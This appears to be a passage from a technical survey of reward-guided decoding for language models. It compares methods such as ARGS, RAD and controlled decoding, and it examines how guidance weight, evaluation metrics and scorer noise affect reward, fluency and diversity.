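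The sample summaries are more mixed than the averages. One post comes from a security guard who helped a man in a wheelchair. In the single-beam summary, the guard helped because he had headphones in, which is wrong. The 5-beam summary gets the story right, mainly because it copies most of its sentences from the post, and the 20-beam summary is nearly identical. For a post about an injury at work, the 20-beam output gives a reasonable summary and then starts copying the post from the beginning. For a third post, the 20-beam summary is short and good.

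Rafailov and colleagues take the growing length as a sign of reward over-optimization. This is plausible, since summaries that people prefer are often longer, but the length could also come from how the software ranked beams. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability of a text, which is why wide beams shortened the output of GPT-2. If the software instead ranked beams by log-probability per token, as some popular software does by default, a long passage of copying would score very well, because copied text is easy to predict. The decline in quality would then be partly a version of the beam search curse and only partly caused by the learned reward.

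### Choosing more often

Blockwise best-of-K keeps the best of K short continuations and goes on from there. Shorter blocks mean more selections per text, and each selection moves the text away from the base model.

The size of each move follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the base model's blocks that score lower than a given block. For blocks drawn from the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of K it has density K u^(K−1), because the other K − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

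∫ K u^(K−1) log( K u^(K−1) ) du = log K − (K − 1)/K

For K = 4 this is 0.64 nats per selection. The next table adds it up over a text of 128 tokens.

| Block length | Selections | KL bound, K = 4 | KL bound, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 32 tokens | 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 8 tokens | 16 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 token | 128 | 81 | 235 |

Choosing more often raises the bound much faster than choosing among more candidates. Quadrupling K roughly triples the bound, whereas going from one choice per text to one per token multiplies it by 128. A limit of 10 nats per response, as in Mudgal and colleagues, easily allows 32-token blocks at K = 4, but it doesn't allow selection at every token if the bound is close to the true value.

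For single tokens, the divergence is usually smaller than the formula gives. The formula assumes that no two candidates are identical or tied, but four draws of the next token are often the same token. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, the divergence is 0.10 nats when the scorer ranks the common token higher and 0.22 when it ranks the other higher, compared with the bound of 0.64. The 81 nats are therefore an upper bound that real text would not reach.

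A large divergence would also be acceptable if it raised the reward enough. Suppose that each block contributes independently to the value of the text and that the scorer is exact. Selecting separately for each of m blocks then gives √m times the gain of selecting once among the same number of whole texts, with m times the KL divergence. Since the gain from a single selection also grows roughly with the square root of its divergence, block length hardly affects the trade-off. Choosing among 6 candidates for each of three blocks gains 2.2 standard deviations of reward with a divergence of 2.9 nats, about the same as choosing once among 50 whole texts. Mudgal and colleagues found a similar match when they used reply length as the reward. Their blockwise method with K = 6 produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. With a good scorer, frequent selection can therefore achieve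 a similar result with 6 drafts instead of 50.

With a noisy scorer, however, shorter blocks are harder to rank, because their true values differ less while the noise can stay as large. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation as the true value of a whole 128-token text. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.71 for whole texts, 0.45 for 32-token blocks and 0.09 for single tokens, and the gain for a given KL divergence shrinks in proportion to the correlation. Real scorers should do better than this on short blocks, because all the candidates share a prefix and any error about the prefix cancels, but the signal in a single token is still weak.

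Experiments by Mudgal and colleagues gave a similar result. When they steered replies towards helpfulness and harmlessness, shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL divergence. Blocks longer than 32 tokens, which they did not test, would have lost most of the method's savings over best-of-K. However, the KL figures in this comparison are upper bounds from the formula, not measurements. The formula overstates the divergence more for short blocks, which may explain part of their apparent disadvantage.

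In the same setting, adding the score to every token's log-probability improved little on fine-tuning methods, selecting among blocks improved on them substantially, and choosing among whole replies (best-of-K) did best. That ranking also reflects how accurate the scorers were. Best-of-K used the reward model itself, which matched human preferences on 71% of test pairs, while the prefix scorers matched them on 63%, even when scoring finished replies.

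The length experiment isolates the scorer's influence better. Mudgal and colleagues ran the same blockwise search with two prefix scorers that differed only in how they learned to predict the final length. One matched best-of-K, while the other did much worse. They suspect this is because its predictions for finished replies were much noisier. Both scorers gave good results when their weighted scores were used to adjust the probabilities of single tokens. A noisy score can thus be usable for small changes to the probabilities but fail when the program always takes the top candidate.

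## How are reward, diversity and coherence measured?

Researchers need several measures with different weaknesses, taken at many guidance weights, to tell whether guidance has improved a text. Each common measure gives good scores to some kind of bad text that strong guidance can produce. A text stuck in a loop, for example, can have a better perplexity than good prose.

### Reward

Average reward is the mean score of the finished texts over a set of prompts. Khanov and colleagues compute it with the same reward model that guides their decoding. This makes it the proxy reward, which rises when texts exploit the reward model as well as when they improve.

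A held-out scorer, which takes no part in decoding, gives better evidence if its mistakes differ from those of the scorer that guides decoding. To reduce toxicity, Deng and Raffel guide decoding with a small model trained on rated comments and measure the result with the Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. In their sentiment test, the guiding scorer and the grading classifier are less independent because both were trained on the same film reviews. Two of the fine-tuning methods in that comparison also used the grading classifier during training, which gives them an advantage. A held-out scorer can also change over time, as the Perspective API does, so Deng and Raffel rescored the text from every method they compared.

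Toxicity scores can also depend on the number of samples. One measure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If 2% of continuations are toxic, that chance is 40%, but with 10 continuations it would be 18%.

### Perplexity and repetition

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity under a second language model:

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

where n is the number of tokens. Lower values usually count as more fluent.

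Measures of diversity within a text count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. The type-token ratio does the same for single words. Khanov and colleagues multiply three shares together:

diversity = (unique 2-grams / all 2-grams) × (unique 3-grams / all 3-grams) × (unique 4-grams / all 4-grams)

A 20-token text that repeats the same four tokens in order has 19 two-token runs, 18 three-token runs and 17 four-token runs, but only four different runs of each length. Its diversity is 4/19 × 4/18 × 4/17, or 0.011. If the second model gives each of the first four tokens a probability of 1%, and each later token 90% because it continues an obvious pattern, the text's perplexity is 2.7. The table compares this text with two others, using made-up token probabilities.

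| 20-token text | Distinct-1 | N-gram product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens in a loop | 0.20 | 0.011 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary sentence with three repeated words | 0.85 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Twenty different words at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |

The loop has the best perplexity and the random words have the best diversity. Reading the two columns together exposes both.

N-gram measures also depend on length. Extending the loop to 40 tokens lowers its product from 0.011 to 0.001, although the pattern is the same. Comparisons are therefore fair only between texts of equal length, and guidance often changes the length. The highest diversity is also not the best. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025) reports products of 0.94 to 0.95 for human writing, using continuations of up to 256 tokens.

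Perplexity has a similar problem with its direction. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, split its logarithm into two parts:

log perplexity = KL divergence from the second model + entropy of the generated text

with both parts counted per token. Text can therefore score better by becoming more like what the second model would write or simply by becoming less varied. If the entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token and the divergence stays the same, perplexity falls by about 10%. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that the lowest possible perplexity comes from writing the second model's single most probable text every time. This beats even the second model's own samples. The perplexity of human text is thus a better target than the lowest value available.

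### Fit with the prompt

Khanov and colleagues estimate coherence by turning the prompt and the continuation into vectors, u and v, with a sentence-embedding model and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

u · v / ( ‖u‖ ‖v‖ )

When coherence is measured as similarity to the prompt, a response that copies the prompt scores a perfect 1. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that refusals can also score well because they resemble the prompt. For example, one model that was asked to tell a secret replied, "I don't have secrets to share." A good response to "share an observation" can score low because it need not resemble the request at all.

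Other papers define coherence as the average log-probability of the continuation, given the prompt, under a second language model. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so repetitive loops score well. In Ding and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text, greedy search scored −0.78 (a perplexity of 2.2) and human writing scored −2.43 (a perplexity of 11). The greedy text had an n-gram product of 0.17, compared with 0.94 for the human text.

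### Comparing whole collections of text

A model that gives the same polished reply to every prompt can score well on all the measures above except fit with the prompt. Detecting this requires comparing samples with each other. Self-BLEU averages the BLEU overlap between each sample and the rest. Macocco and colleagues instead use the average cosine similarity between pairs of samples. High overlap is not always a fault, since texts steered towards a topic such as carrots should have something in common, and very low overlap can mean that the samples are random noise.

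MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups. Let P be the share of human texts in each group and Q the share of generated texts. For a mixture M = aP + (1 − a)Q, KL(P ‖ M) is large when the generator misses kinds of text that people write, and KL(Q ‖ M) is large when it writes kinds that people don't. MAUVE converts each divergence to exp(−c × KL), where c is a constant, and plots the two values against each other as a varies from 0 to 1. The score is the area under this curve, which is 1 if P and Q match.

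Franca and Tong tested these measures on nonsense text they generated without a language model. They compared it with human web text and with text from two diffusion language models, Plaid and MDLM, which generate text by refining all its tokens together. Entropy here is unigram entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is the fraction of the text's tokens that are w.

| Text (1,024 tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
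|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| The 400 commonest tokens in a loop | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| 512 random tokens, written twice | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Random common phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |

The looped list has nearly the perplexity of human text and the highest entropy in the table. The first pass through the list must be hard to predict, but later passes only repeat it. Self-BLEU detects the loop because every sample is identical, but it doesn't detect the random tokens written twice. The n-gram product would, since it can't exceed about one eighth when the second half copies the first. Unlike the four-token loop, the random phrases are varied nonsense, and their perplexity is lower than that of MDLM's output.

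MAUVE rejects all the nonsense, but it needs suitable human text for comparison, which rarely exists for a text steered towards an unusual topic or style. Small samples also inflate its scores. Every trained generator in Franca and Tong's test scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew.

### KL divergence and win rates

KL divergence from the base model, summed over each text and averaged over many texts, can be computed without an outside scorer. But a cheerful sentence and a garbled one can be equally far from the base model, and the sum grows with text length.

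A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the guided text. Khanov and colleagues instead report wins and ties combined, and ARGS scored 64.3% against greedy decoding on 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Two equally good systems would both exceed 50% on this measure if there were any ties, because each gets credit for every tie. If 29% of comparisons were ties, both would score about 64%, so readers need wins, losses and ties reported separately to interpret the result.

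Judges may also favour length. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by padding an answer with repeated sentences, which makes it longer and strictly worse. A judge who sees one pair at a time also can't notice that a system writes the same thing every time.

### Do the measures agree with people?

Macocco and colleagues tested perplexity on text from four small models that they had steered towards 60 concepts by prompting, fine-tuning or changing the models' internal activations. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the correlation with a judge model's fluency ratings was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio. Some steered models repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, while some vivid, unusual sentences had high perplexity. The type-token ratio did well because repetition was the main fault,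 and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage.

Perplexity is more useful when the text is not degenerate. Among Franca and Tong's 12 trained generators, it had a correlation of 0.90 with the preferences of Nemotron, a large judge model. Adding the four nonsense generators reduced this to 0.46. Raising λ can make text degenerate, so perplexity may be a good guide at low weights but misleading at high ones. Replacing GPT-2 with a better second model is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove for a broad class of transformers that if a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, it also assigns very low perplexity to another sequence that it predicts wrongly.

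In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways and also paraphrased them harmlessly. The table shows how far some of these changes moved each measure from its value for human text, in standard deviations of that measure across samples of human text. CHORD, the paper's own measure, compares the internal states of a 27-billion-parameter model as it processes each passage with a prompt about coherence.

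| Change to the text | Perplexity | Entropy | MAUVE (GPT-2 vectors) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 6.0 |
| Contradictions | 1.1 | 0.6 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Sentences reordered | 7.4 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 358 |
| Words shuffled | 46.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 740 |
| Sentences repeated | 62.4 | 0.9 | 56.5 | 857 |

Perplexity detects repetition in this test because a departure from the human value counts in either direction. Perplexity and entropy both miss contradictions, and MAUVE's response to them is no greater than its response to a paraphrase. MAUVE depends heavily on the model that supplies its vectors. Replacing GPT-2 with ELECTRA raises MAUVE's response to shuffled words from 1.1 to 72.5.

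Liu and colleagues also compared the measures with 3,240 human judgments of text from eight GPT-2 settings, none of which used guidance. For judgments of whether the text made sense, the rank correlation was 0.98 for CHORD, 0.93 for MAUVE with ELECTRA, 0.88 for perplexity and −0.19 for MAUVE with GPT-2. With only eight settings, a correlation of 0.98 means that two adjacent settings swapped places in the ranking, so the differences among the top three measures are small.

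Model judges agree with people fairly well on average. In Macocco and colleagues' study, the judge and a person gave the same fluency rating, on a scale of 0 to 2, to 85% of nearly 1,200 continuations. Their agreement was 0.62 after correction for chance, whereas the human raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.82 on a small shared set covering several qualities. Franca and Tong found a rank correlation of 0.67 between Nemotron and nine people, who made 300 comparisons of 35-word excerpts. Such short excerpts reveal little about coherence, and people rated two of the models above real human text.

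Other judges did worse. One of Franca and Tong's four, MiniMax-M3, rated 93% of comparisons as ties and ranked randomly drawn common words third out of 21 sources of text, behind only human writing and Plaid. In a comparison of two decoding methods by Ding and colleagues, people rated fluency a tie in 67% of pairs, while GPT-4 rated it a tie in 24%. GPT-4 also gave one method between 40.0% and 40.7% of the wins on each of fluency, coherence, informativeness, interest and story development, which suggests that its ratings on the five criteria reflected a single overall judgment. When Zhu and colleagues tested their repetition penalty, an older judge model favored ordinary top-k sampling in 56% of comparisons, but people favored the penalty in 66%, although the human comparison used only 50 examples.

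The most worrying evidence for a sweep of λ is that model judges sometimes overrate bad text. *DETECT* (2025) compared three model judges with human graders on simplified German texts. The two agreed closely on texts that both rated highly, but people gave one cluster of texts less than 20 points and the models gave it between 40 and 100. If this holds for guided text, a model judge will understate the damage at high weights.

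### Drawing a frontier

A frontier shows the range of compromises a method can make between reward and fluency, of which a single setting shows only one. To draw a frontier, an experimenter generates text for the same prompts at several guidance weights, plots average reward against perplexity or KL divergence, and joins the points. Deng and Raffel plot toxicity against perplexity in this way. The experimenter can then compare methods at the same fluency or the same reward.

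Comparing methods at one tuned setting each can produce almost any ranking. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion language models and reversed their order by changing sampling temperatures by no more than 0.1, while every entropy stayed in a plausible range. On the same three curves, one model was best at the entropy of human text and another at the perplexity of human text. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) describes a related problem with min-p, a sampling method that drops tokens far less likely than the top one. Min-p's advantage over older samplers appeared mainly at settings where people rated every sampler's output lower, so nobody seeking the best text would use those settings.

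Comparisons should also account for computation. Deng and Raffel estimate that their method makes decoding take 3.4 times as much computation with GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much with a 65-billion-parameter model. With GPT-2 Large, the same computation would produce about three unguided texts, so choosing the best of three is a fair comparison. Tuning matters too, because a method that gets 50 trials will tend to beat an equally good one that gets five. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), on training software to control machines and play games, reports that the choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of cases. It also reports that searches often found good settings well before the ranking of methods became stable, and that 25 to 50 trials per method were a reasonable compromise.

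One frontier dominates another if it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, but this comparison is only as meaningful as the two metrics plotted. Pynadath and colleagues show that a model with lower perplexity at the same entropy is closer to the reference model, provided unigram entropy ranks the models correctly by their true variety. Franca and Tong's looped list breaks this condition. It has lower perplexity and higher entropy than 11 of their 12 trained generators, so it would dominate them on the plot.

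When frontiers cross, hypervolume reduces each to a single number, the area between the curve and a chosen worst acceptable point. Suppose method A reaches a reward of 1 with a diversity of 0.9, or 3 with 0.6. Method B reaches 2 with 0.8, or 4 with 0.3. Measured from zero on both axes, the areas are 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. If the lowest acceptable diversity is 0.3, the areas become 1.2 and 1.0, so A scores higher. Composite scores involve similar choices. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes Q*Text, which combines coherence, diversity and perplexity using weighted bell-shaped penalties, so its ranking depends on the weights.

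Each point also needs a margin of error. *UNIFUSION* (2026) reports a perplexity of 97.8 ± 1.9 and an entropy of 5.263 ± 0.004 over five random seeds, against 117.3 and 5.279 for a rival. By Pynadath and colleagues' formula, the entropy gap of about 0.016 nats would account for a perplexity difference of less than 2%, but the actual difference is 17%. For guided text, the prompts usually add further variation. Twenty-five continuations of one prompt are not independent tests, so the margin should come from resampling whole prompts.

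### What a sweep should report

A sound sweep starts at λ = 0 and continues until the text has clearly broken down, with the same prompts, length limit, temperature and number of candidates at every weight. At each weight, it measures average reward with both the guiding scorer and a held-out scorer, because over-optimization shows up as a gap between them. It also measures length, KL divergence, perplexity, repetition within texts and overlap between samples, and compares them with the values for unguided text and, if possible, human text. People rate samples from several weights without knowing the weight used for each, including samples from the highest weights, where a model judge's ratings most need checking. Readers also need the computation per text, the number of settings tried for each method, margins of error and some complete texts drawn at random from each weight.

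## What happens to the text as the guidance weight is raised?

In most published sweeps, raising the guidance weight at first improves the target attribute a lot with little loss of fluency, but further increases add little and make the text much less fluent. With some scorers, the reward that steers the decoding eventually falls too. The turning points range from below 1 to several hundred, partly because the scorers use different scales. The most detailed sweeps date from 2023 and used models that are small and old by current standards.

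### Toxicity under RAD

Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic language. The model continued each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time. The scorer was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, which was not used in decoding, and perplexity with GPT-2 XL. In the table, toxicity is the worst score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The number of candidate tokens at each step is k.

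| Weight | Toxicity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Distinct-2, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 | Distinct-2, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.5 | 0.81 | 0.267 | 16.9 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.1 | 0.81 | 0.183 | 17.6 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.7 | 0.81 | 0.146 | 19.0 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.9 | 0.79 | 0.112 | 23.6 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 20.0 | 0.76 | 0.099 | 32.8 | 0.79 |

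Without guidance, toxicity was 0.384 and perplexity 11.3.

Toxicity kept falling up to a weight of 300, so this sweep shows no over-optimization by the held-out measure. But fluency declined faster relative to the gains at higher weights. With k = 20, raising the weight from 10 to 100 lowered toxicity by 0.117 and raised perplexity by 9%, while raising it from 100 to 300 lowered toxicity by 0.049 and raised perplexity by 46%. For each unit of toxicity reduction, log-perplexity rose about ten times as much in the upper range. The theory of tilted distributions predicts this pattern, because at a weight of λ each further unit of expected score adds λ nats of KL divergence.

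There was also little toxicity left to remove above a weight of 100. The chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic fell from 7.6% at a weight of 10 to 0.5% at 100 and 0.1% at 300. For this scorer, a weight of about 100 looks sensible unless a 0.5% chance is too high.

At the highest weights, the text became both less varied and less predictable. Lower variety alone would reduce perplexity, so the wording must have moved away from what GPT-2 XL would write. Over 20 tokens, the rise in log-perplexity between weights of 10 and 300 adds up to about 9 nats for k = 20 and 13 nats for k = 50. If GPT-2 XL is a fair substitute for GPT-2 Large, the KL divergence from the base model rose by at least that much. The strongest settings would then lie near or beyond the 10 nats at which Mudgal and colleagues end their sweeps, even though the continuations were only about a sentence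 long. Longer text would accumulate more divergence at the same weight.

A weight of 300 is usable even though a reward difference of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the odds between two candidates by 20. The scorer's mean squared error on test comments was 0.0147, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.12, and an error of that size would multiply the odds by e³⁶. But the candidates at any step share all their text except the last token, so most of the error is probably common to all of them and cancels. The top-k filter also excludes the tokens to which the base model assigns the lowest probabilities.

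### When more candidates help

Raising k from 20 to 50 made almost no difference to toxicity but increased perplexity at every weight. Much of that increase had little to do with guidance, because a sampler that can choose among 50 tokens draws rare ones more often, whatever the scorer's weight. At a weight of 10, log-perplexity was 0.30 nats per token higher with k = 50 than with k = 20, and at a weight of 300 it was 0.50 higher.

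The extra candidates did increase control over sentiment. Deng and Raffel gave GPT-2 Large 2,500 negative prompts and steered the continuations towards positive sentiment, using a scorer trained on product and film reviews. A separate classifier, trained on some of the same film reviews, judged the results. Each perplexity in this table covers neutral prompts as well as negative ones, because the paper gives a single figure for steering towards positive sentiment.

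| Weight | Positive, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Positive, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0% | 12.9 | 22.4% | 18.0 |
| 20 | 35.2% | 14.6 | 41.6% | 21.0 |
| 30 | 43.9% | 16.7 | 52.3% | 25.0 |
| 40 | 48.4% | 19.2 | 57.9% | 29.0 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 25.1 | 63.6% | 39.2 |

At equal weights, the wider set produces more positive but less fluent text. A weight of 60 with 20 candidates and a weight of 30 with 50 candidates both give a perplexity of 25 and about 53% positive continuations, but the wider set's wording is more varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.81 against 0.73. At lower perplexities the narrow set gives more control, and above 25 only the wider set has results. When Deng and Raffel steered positive prompts towards negative sentiment, the two sets gave equal control at a perplexity of about 23, and the wider set gave more control above that.

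The tasks probably differ because of what the first 20 candidate tokens contain. Some of these tokens are inoffensive after almost any harmless opening, but after a hostile one there may be no favourable word among them, and no weight can promote a token that the filter has removed. Results for neutral prompts fit this explanation. With 20 candidates, 86% of continuations were positive at a weight of 10, and widening the set to 50 added less than one percentage point at any weight. Raising the weight from 10 to 60 increased the positive share only to 97%, while perplexity nearly doubled. The best weight therefore depends on how far the prompt is from the target.

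One of RAD's positive samples shows what mild over-steering can look like. The sample continues the opening "Meanwhile the iron and lead" by describing industries that provide "a great deal of economic and social support", and ends after 20 tokens with another "a great". The text is grammatical, but its praise is generic and already repetitive.

### The same scorer on larger models

Deng and Raffel also used the toxicity scorer to guide Meta's first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used 20 candidates and weights of up to 500. These are the results for the 65-billion-parameter model.

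| Weight | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.337 | 10.4 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.288 | 11.3 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.232 | 12.3 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.197 | 14.6 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.133 | 28.6 | 0.70 |

The unguided row uses nucleus sampling and the others use top-k sampling, so the first increase in weight also comes with a change of sampler. When the weight rose from 200 to 500, perplexity almost doubled and variety dropped sharply. The smaller LLaMA models behaved in nearly the same way, so making the base model nine times larger had little effect on how much the text degraded.

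Guidance was less efficient with LLaMA 7B than with GPT-2 Large. LLaMA needed a weight of 200 to reach the toxicity that GPT-2 reached at 50, and its perplexity at that weight was 17.4, compared with 13.1 for GPT-2. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because the scorer shares its vocabulary with GPT-2 but not with LLaMA. LLaMA splits text at different points, so the scorer may be rating fragments in a form that was rare in its training data. They suggest using a scorer from the same family as the base model. Their explanation is plausible, but LLaMA and GPT-2 also differ in how they spread probability over candidates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

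### ARGS and the fall in its own reward

Khanov and colleagues varied the guidance weight in ARGS on a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the answers people preferred in helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They selected tokens greedily and generated up to 128 per response. They used the same reward model to guide decoding and to grade the finished responses.

As the weight increased, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell. Coherence, measured as similarity to the prompt, stayed close to that of ordinary greedy decoding at weights of 0.5 and 1 but fell at large weights. Variety within each response was generally higher than without guidance. The test results below are for a weight of 1.5, which gave the highest average reward on validation data.

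| Base model | Decoding | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | Greedy | 5.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Original LLaMA-7B | Greedy | 3.98 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Original LLaMA-7B | ARGS, greedy | 5.03 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

On the fine-tuned model, coherence had already fallen slightly at the weight that gave the highest reward. On the original model, coherence improved, presumably because its unguided answers were often off the point. A moderate weight can therefore help or harm coherence, depending on the quality of the model's unguided text.

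Khanov and colleagues found little difference between 10 and 40 candidates. Greedy selection explains much of this. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the thirtieth has 0.001, then at a weight of 1.5 the thirtieth is chosen only if its reward is 4.1 higher, whereas guidance raised the reward of whole responses by an average of 1.1. RAD samples its tokens, so the thirtieth can appear in the text even without a higher reward. The number of candidates may still matter for greedy selection with a different scorer or a higher weight, as it did in the sweep on Reddit summaries from *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

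The decline in reward in the ARGS sweep shows over-steering. If the decoder had only been exploiting the scorer, the scorer's ratings would have risen.

### Is short-sighted token choice to blame?

Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the response as a whole. For example, suppose that adding token A gives a fragment that scores 1.0 but leads to a finished response that scores 0.5, while adding token B gives a fragment that scores 0.8 and leads to a finished response that scores 1.2. The base model prefers B by 0.5 nats. Greedy guided decoding then picks B at weights below 2.5 and A at weights above it, so raising the weight past 2.5 lowers the final reward from 1.2 to 0.5. The base model's preference helps at lower weights because words that lead to sensible text tend to be more probable.

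The suggestion must be right in a broad sense, because the fragment scores predicted the finished responses' scores poorly. This may be because a fragment can be good so far and still lead to a poor response, or because the reward model misjudges unfinished text. The ARGS results include only the rewards of finished responses, which are consistent with both explanations.

If short-sightedness is the main problem, a scorer that looks ahead should fix it. Rashid and colleagues built FaRMA, which learns to give each fragment the score of its best one-token extension. Repeated over a whole text, this rule gives the opening the score of its best possible ending. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the opening of the best response never scores below any other opening. Controlled decoding has no such guarantee, because its value function averages over good and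 bad endings.

A separate reward model graded the following responses, and the margins are standard errors.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 1B | Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 1.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 1.24 ± 0.13 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 1.41 ± 0.18 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 1.80 ± 0.18 |

FaRMA's lead over ARGS is fairly convincing on summaries but could be due to chance on dialogue, where the averages come from only 50 responses. Looking ahead seems to help, but the comparison uses one setting per method, so it doesn't show whether FaRMA's reward would also decline at higher weights. Taking the best of many learned scores also has a weakness, because the highest score is often an overestimate.

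Looking ahead doesn't always help, though. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, controlled decoding lowered reward at small weights in a setting where ARGS raised it. An accurate forecast of the ending would prevent the decline that Khanov and colleagues describe, but a value function that is inaccurate on the text being generated can give worse results than a reward model that doesn't look ahead.

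Xu and colleagues attribute their own difficulties with ARGS to this kind of inaccuracy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu 2, a family of instruction-following models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The original work's weight of 1.5 produced gibberish, so they searched for the largest weight that didn't and settled on 0.4. They observed that gibberish often set in as responses got longer, as would be expected if errors compounded.

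Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a reward model trained on complete responses rates partial ones inaccurately, particularly in long answers. A simpler explanation is a change in the scale of the scores. They trained a new reward model for this test, and if its scores were spread about four times as widely as the original's, a weight of 0.4 would have roughly the same effect as 1.5 did before. Under either explanation, copying the published weight would produce gibberish.

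### Controlled decoding stops before any collapse

Mudgal and colleagues varied the strength of their prefix scorers on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and plotted the results against KL divergence instead of the guidance weight. They based the plots' limit of 10 nats on earlier work, not on a breakdown in this sweep, so the curves don't show where the text would collapse.

Within the limit, the result depended heavily on the reward. They first used reply length, for which the proxy and true reward are the same. Adding the weighted score to each token's log-probability then gave longer replies than three fine-tuning methods did at the same KL divergence. When the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness, judged by the larger PaLM 2-L, the same token-by-token guidance improved little on fine-tuning.

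The low accuracy of the helpfulness scorers probably explains part of this contrast. Their accuracy was about the same on training pairs as on test pairs, so they had learned little from the training data rather than overfitting to it. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy data. Raising the weight on such a scorer increases KL divergence faster than it increases helpfulness. This fits the dialogue results in the table above, where controlled decoding gained 0.06 over no guidance, about half of one standard error.

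In another experiment by Mudgal and colleagues, steering whole blocks of text towards helpfulness also lengthened the replies. When they added a length penalty to keep replies at their original size, the win rate fell. So the original gain in win rate depended partly on longer replies, either because the extra text was useful or because the judge favoured longer replies.

### Does the pattern hold on newer models?

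More recently, Wang and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they raised the weight in ARGS on Qwen3-8B, and Zhou and colleagues found it when they raised the weight in mean-reward guidance on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q♯, stayed stable as the weight rose. A decline is therefore common but not inevitable, and it depends on the scoring rule as well as the weight.

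A scorer that is a language model may fail in a different way. In Xu and colleagues' GenARM, as the weight rises without limit, greedy decoding approaches what the scorer would write alone. If the scorer has stayed fluent, the text should be dull or repetitive rather than a string of random fragments. But its training only rewards giving preferred answers a higher total score, which doesn't guarantee fluency.

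*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to models that describe images, and always takes the most probable token. Its scorer has 1.5 billion parameters and guides models with up to 27.5 billion. With a very high weight, the scorer would in effect determine the output, and the larger model's abilities would go unused.

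Xu and colleagues tested GenARM at a weight of 1, and GPT-4 preferred it to ARGS in 65% of comparisons and preferred ARGS in 26%. In an experiment with two scorers on the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, they raised the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 while lowering the weight on harmlessness from 5 to 0. The results show how one goal trades off against the other, but they give little evidence of how far a program can raise both weights before fluency suffers.

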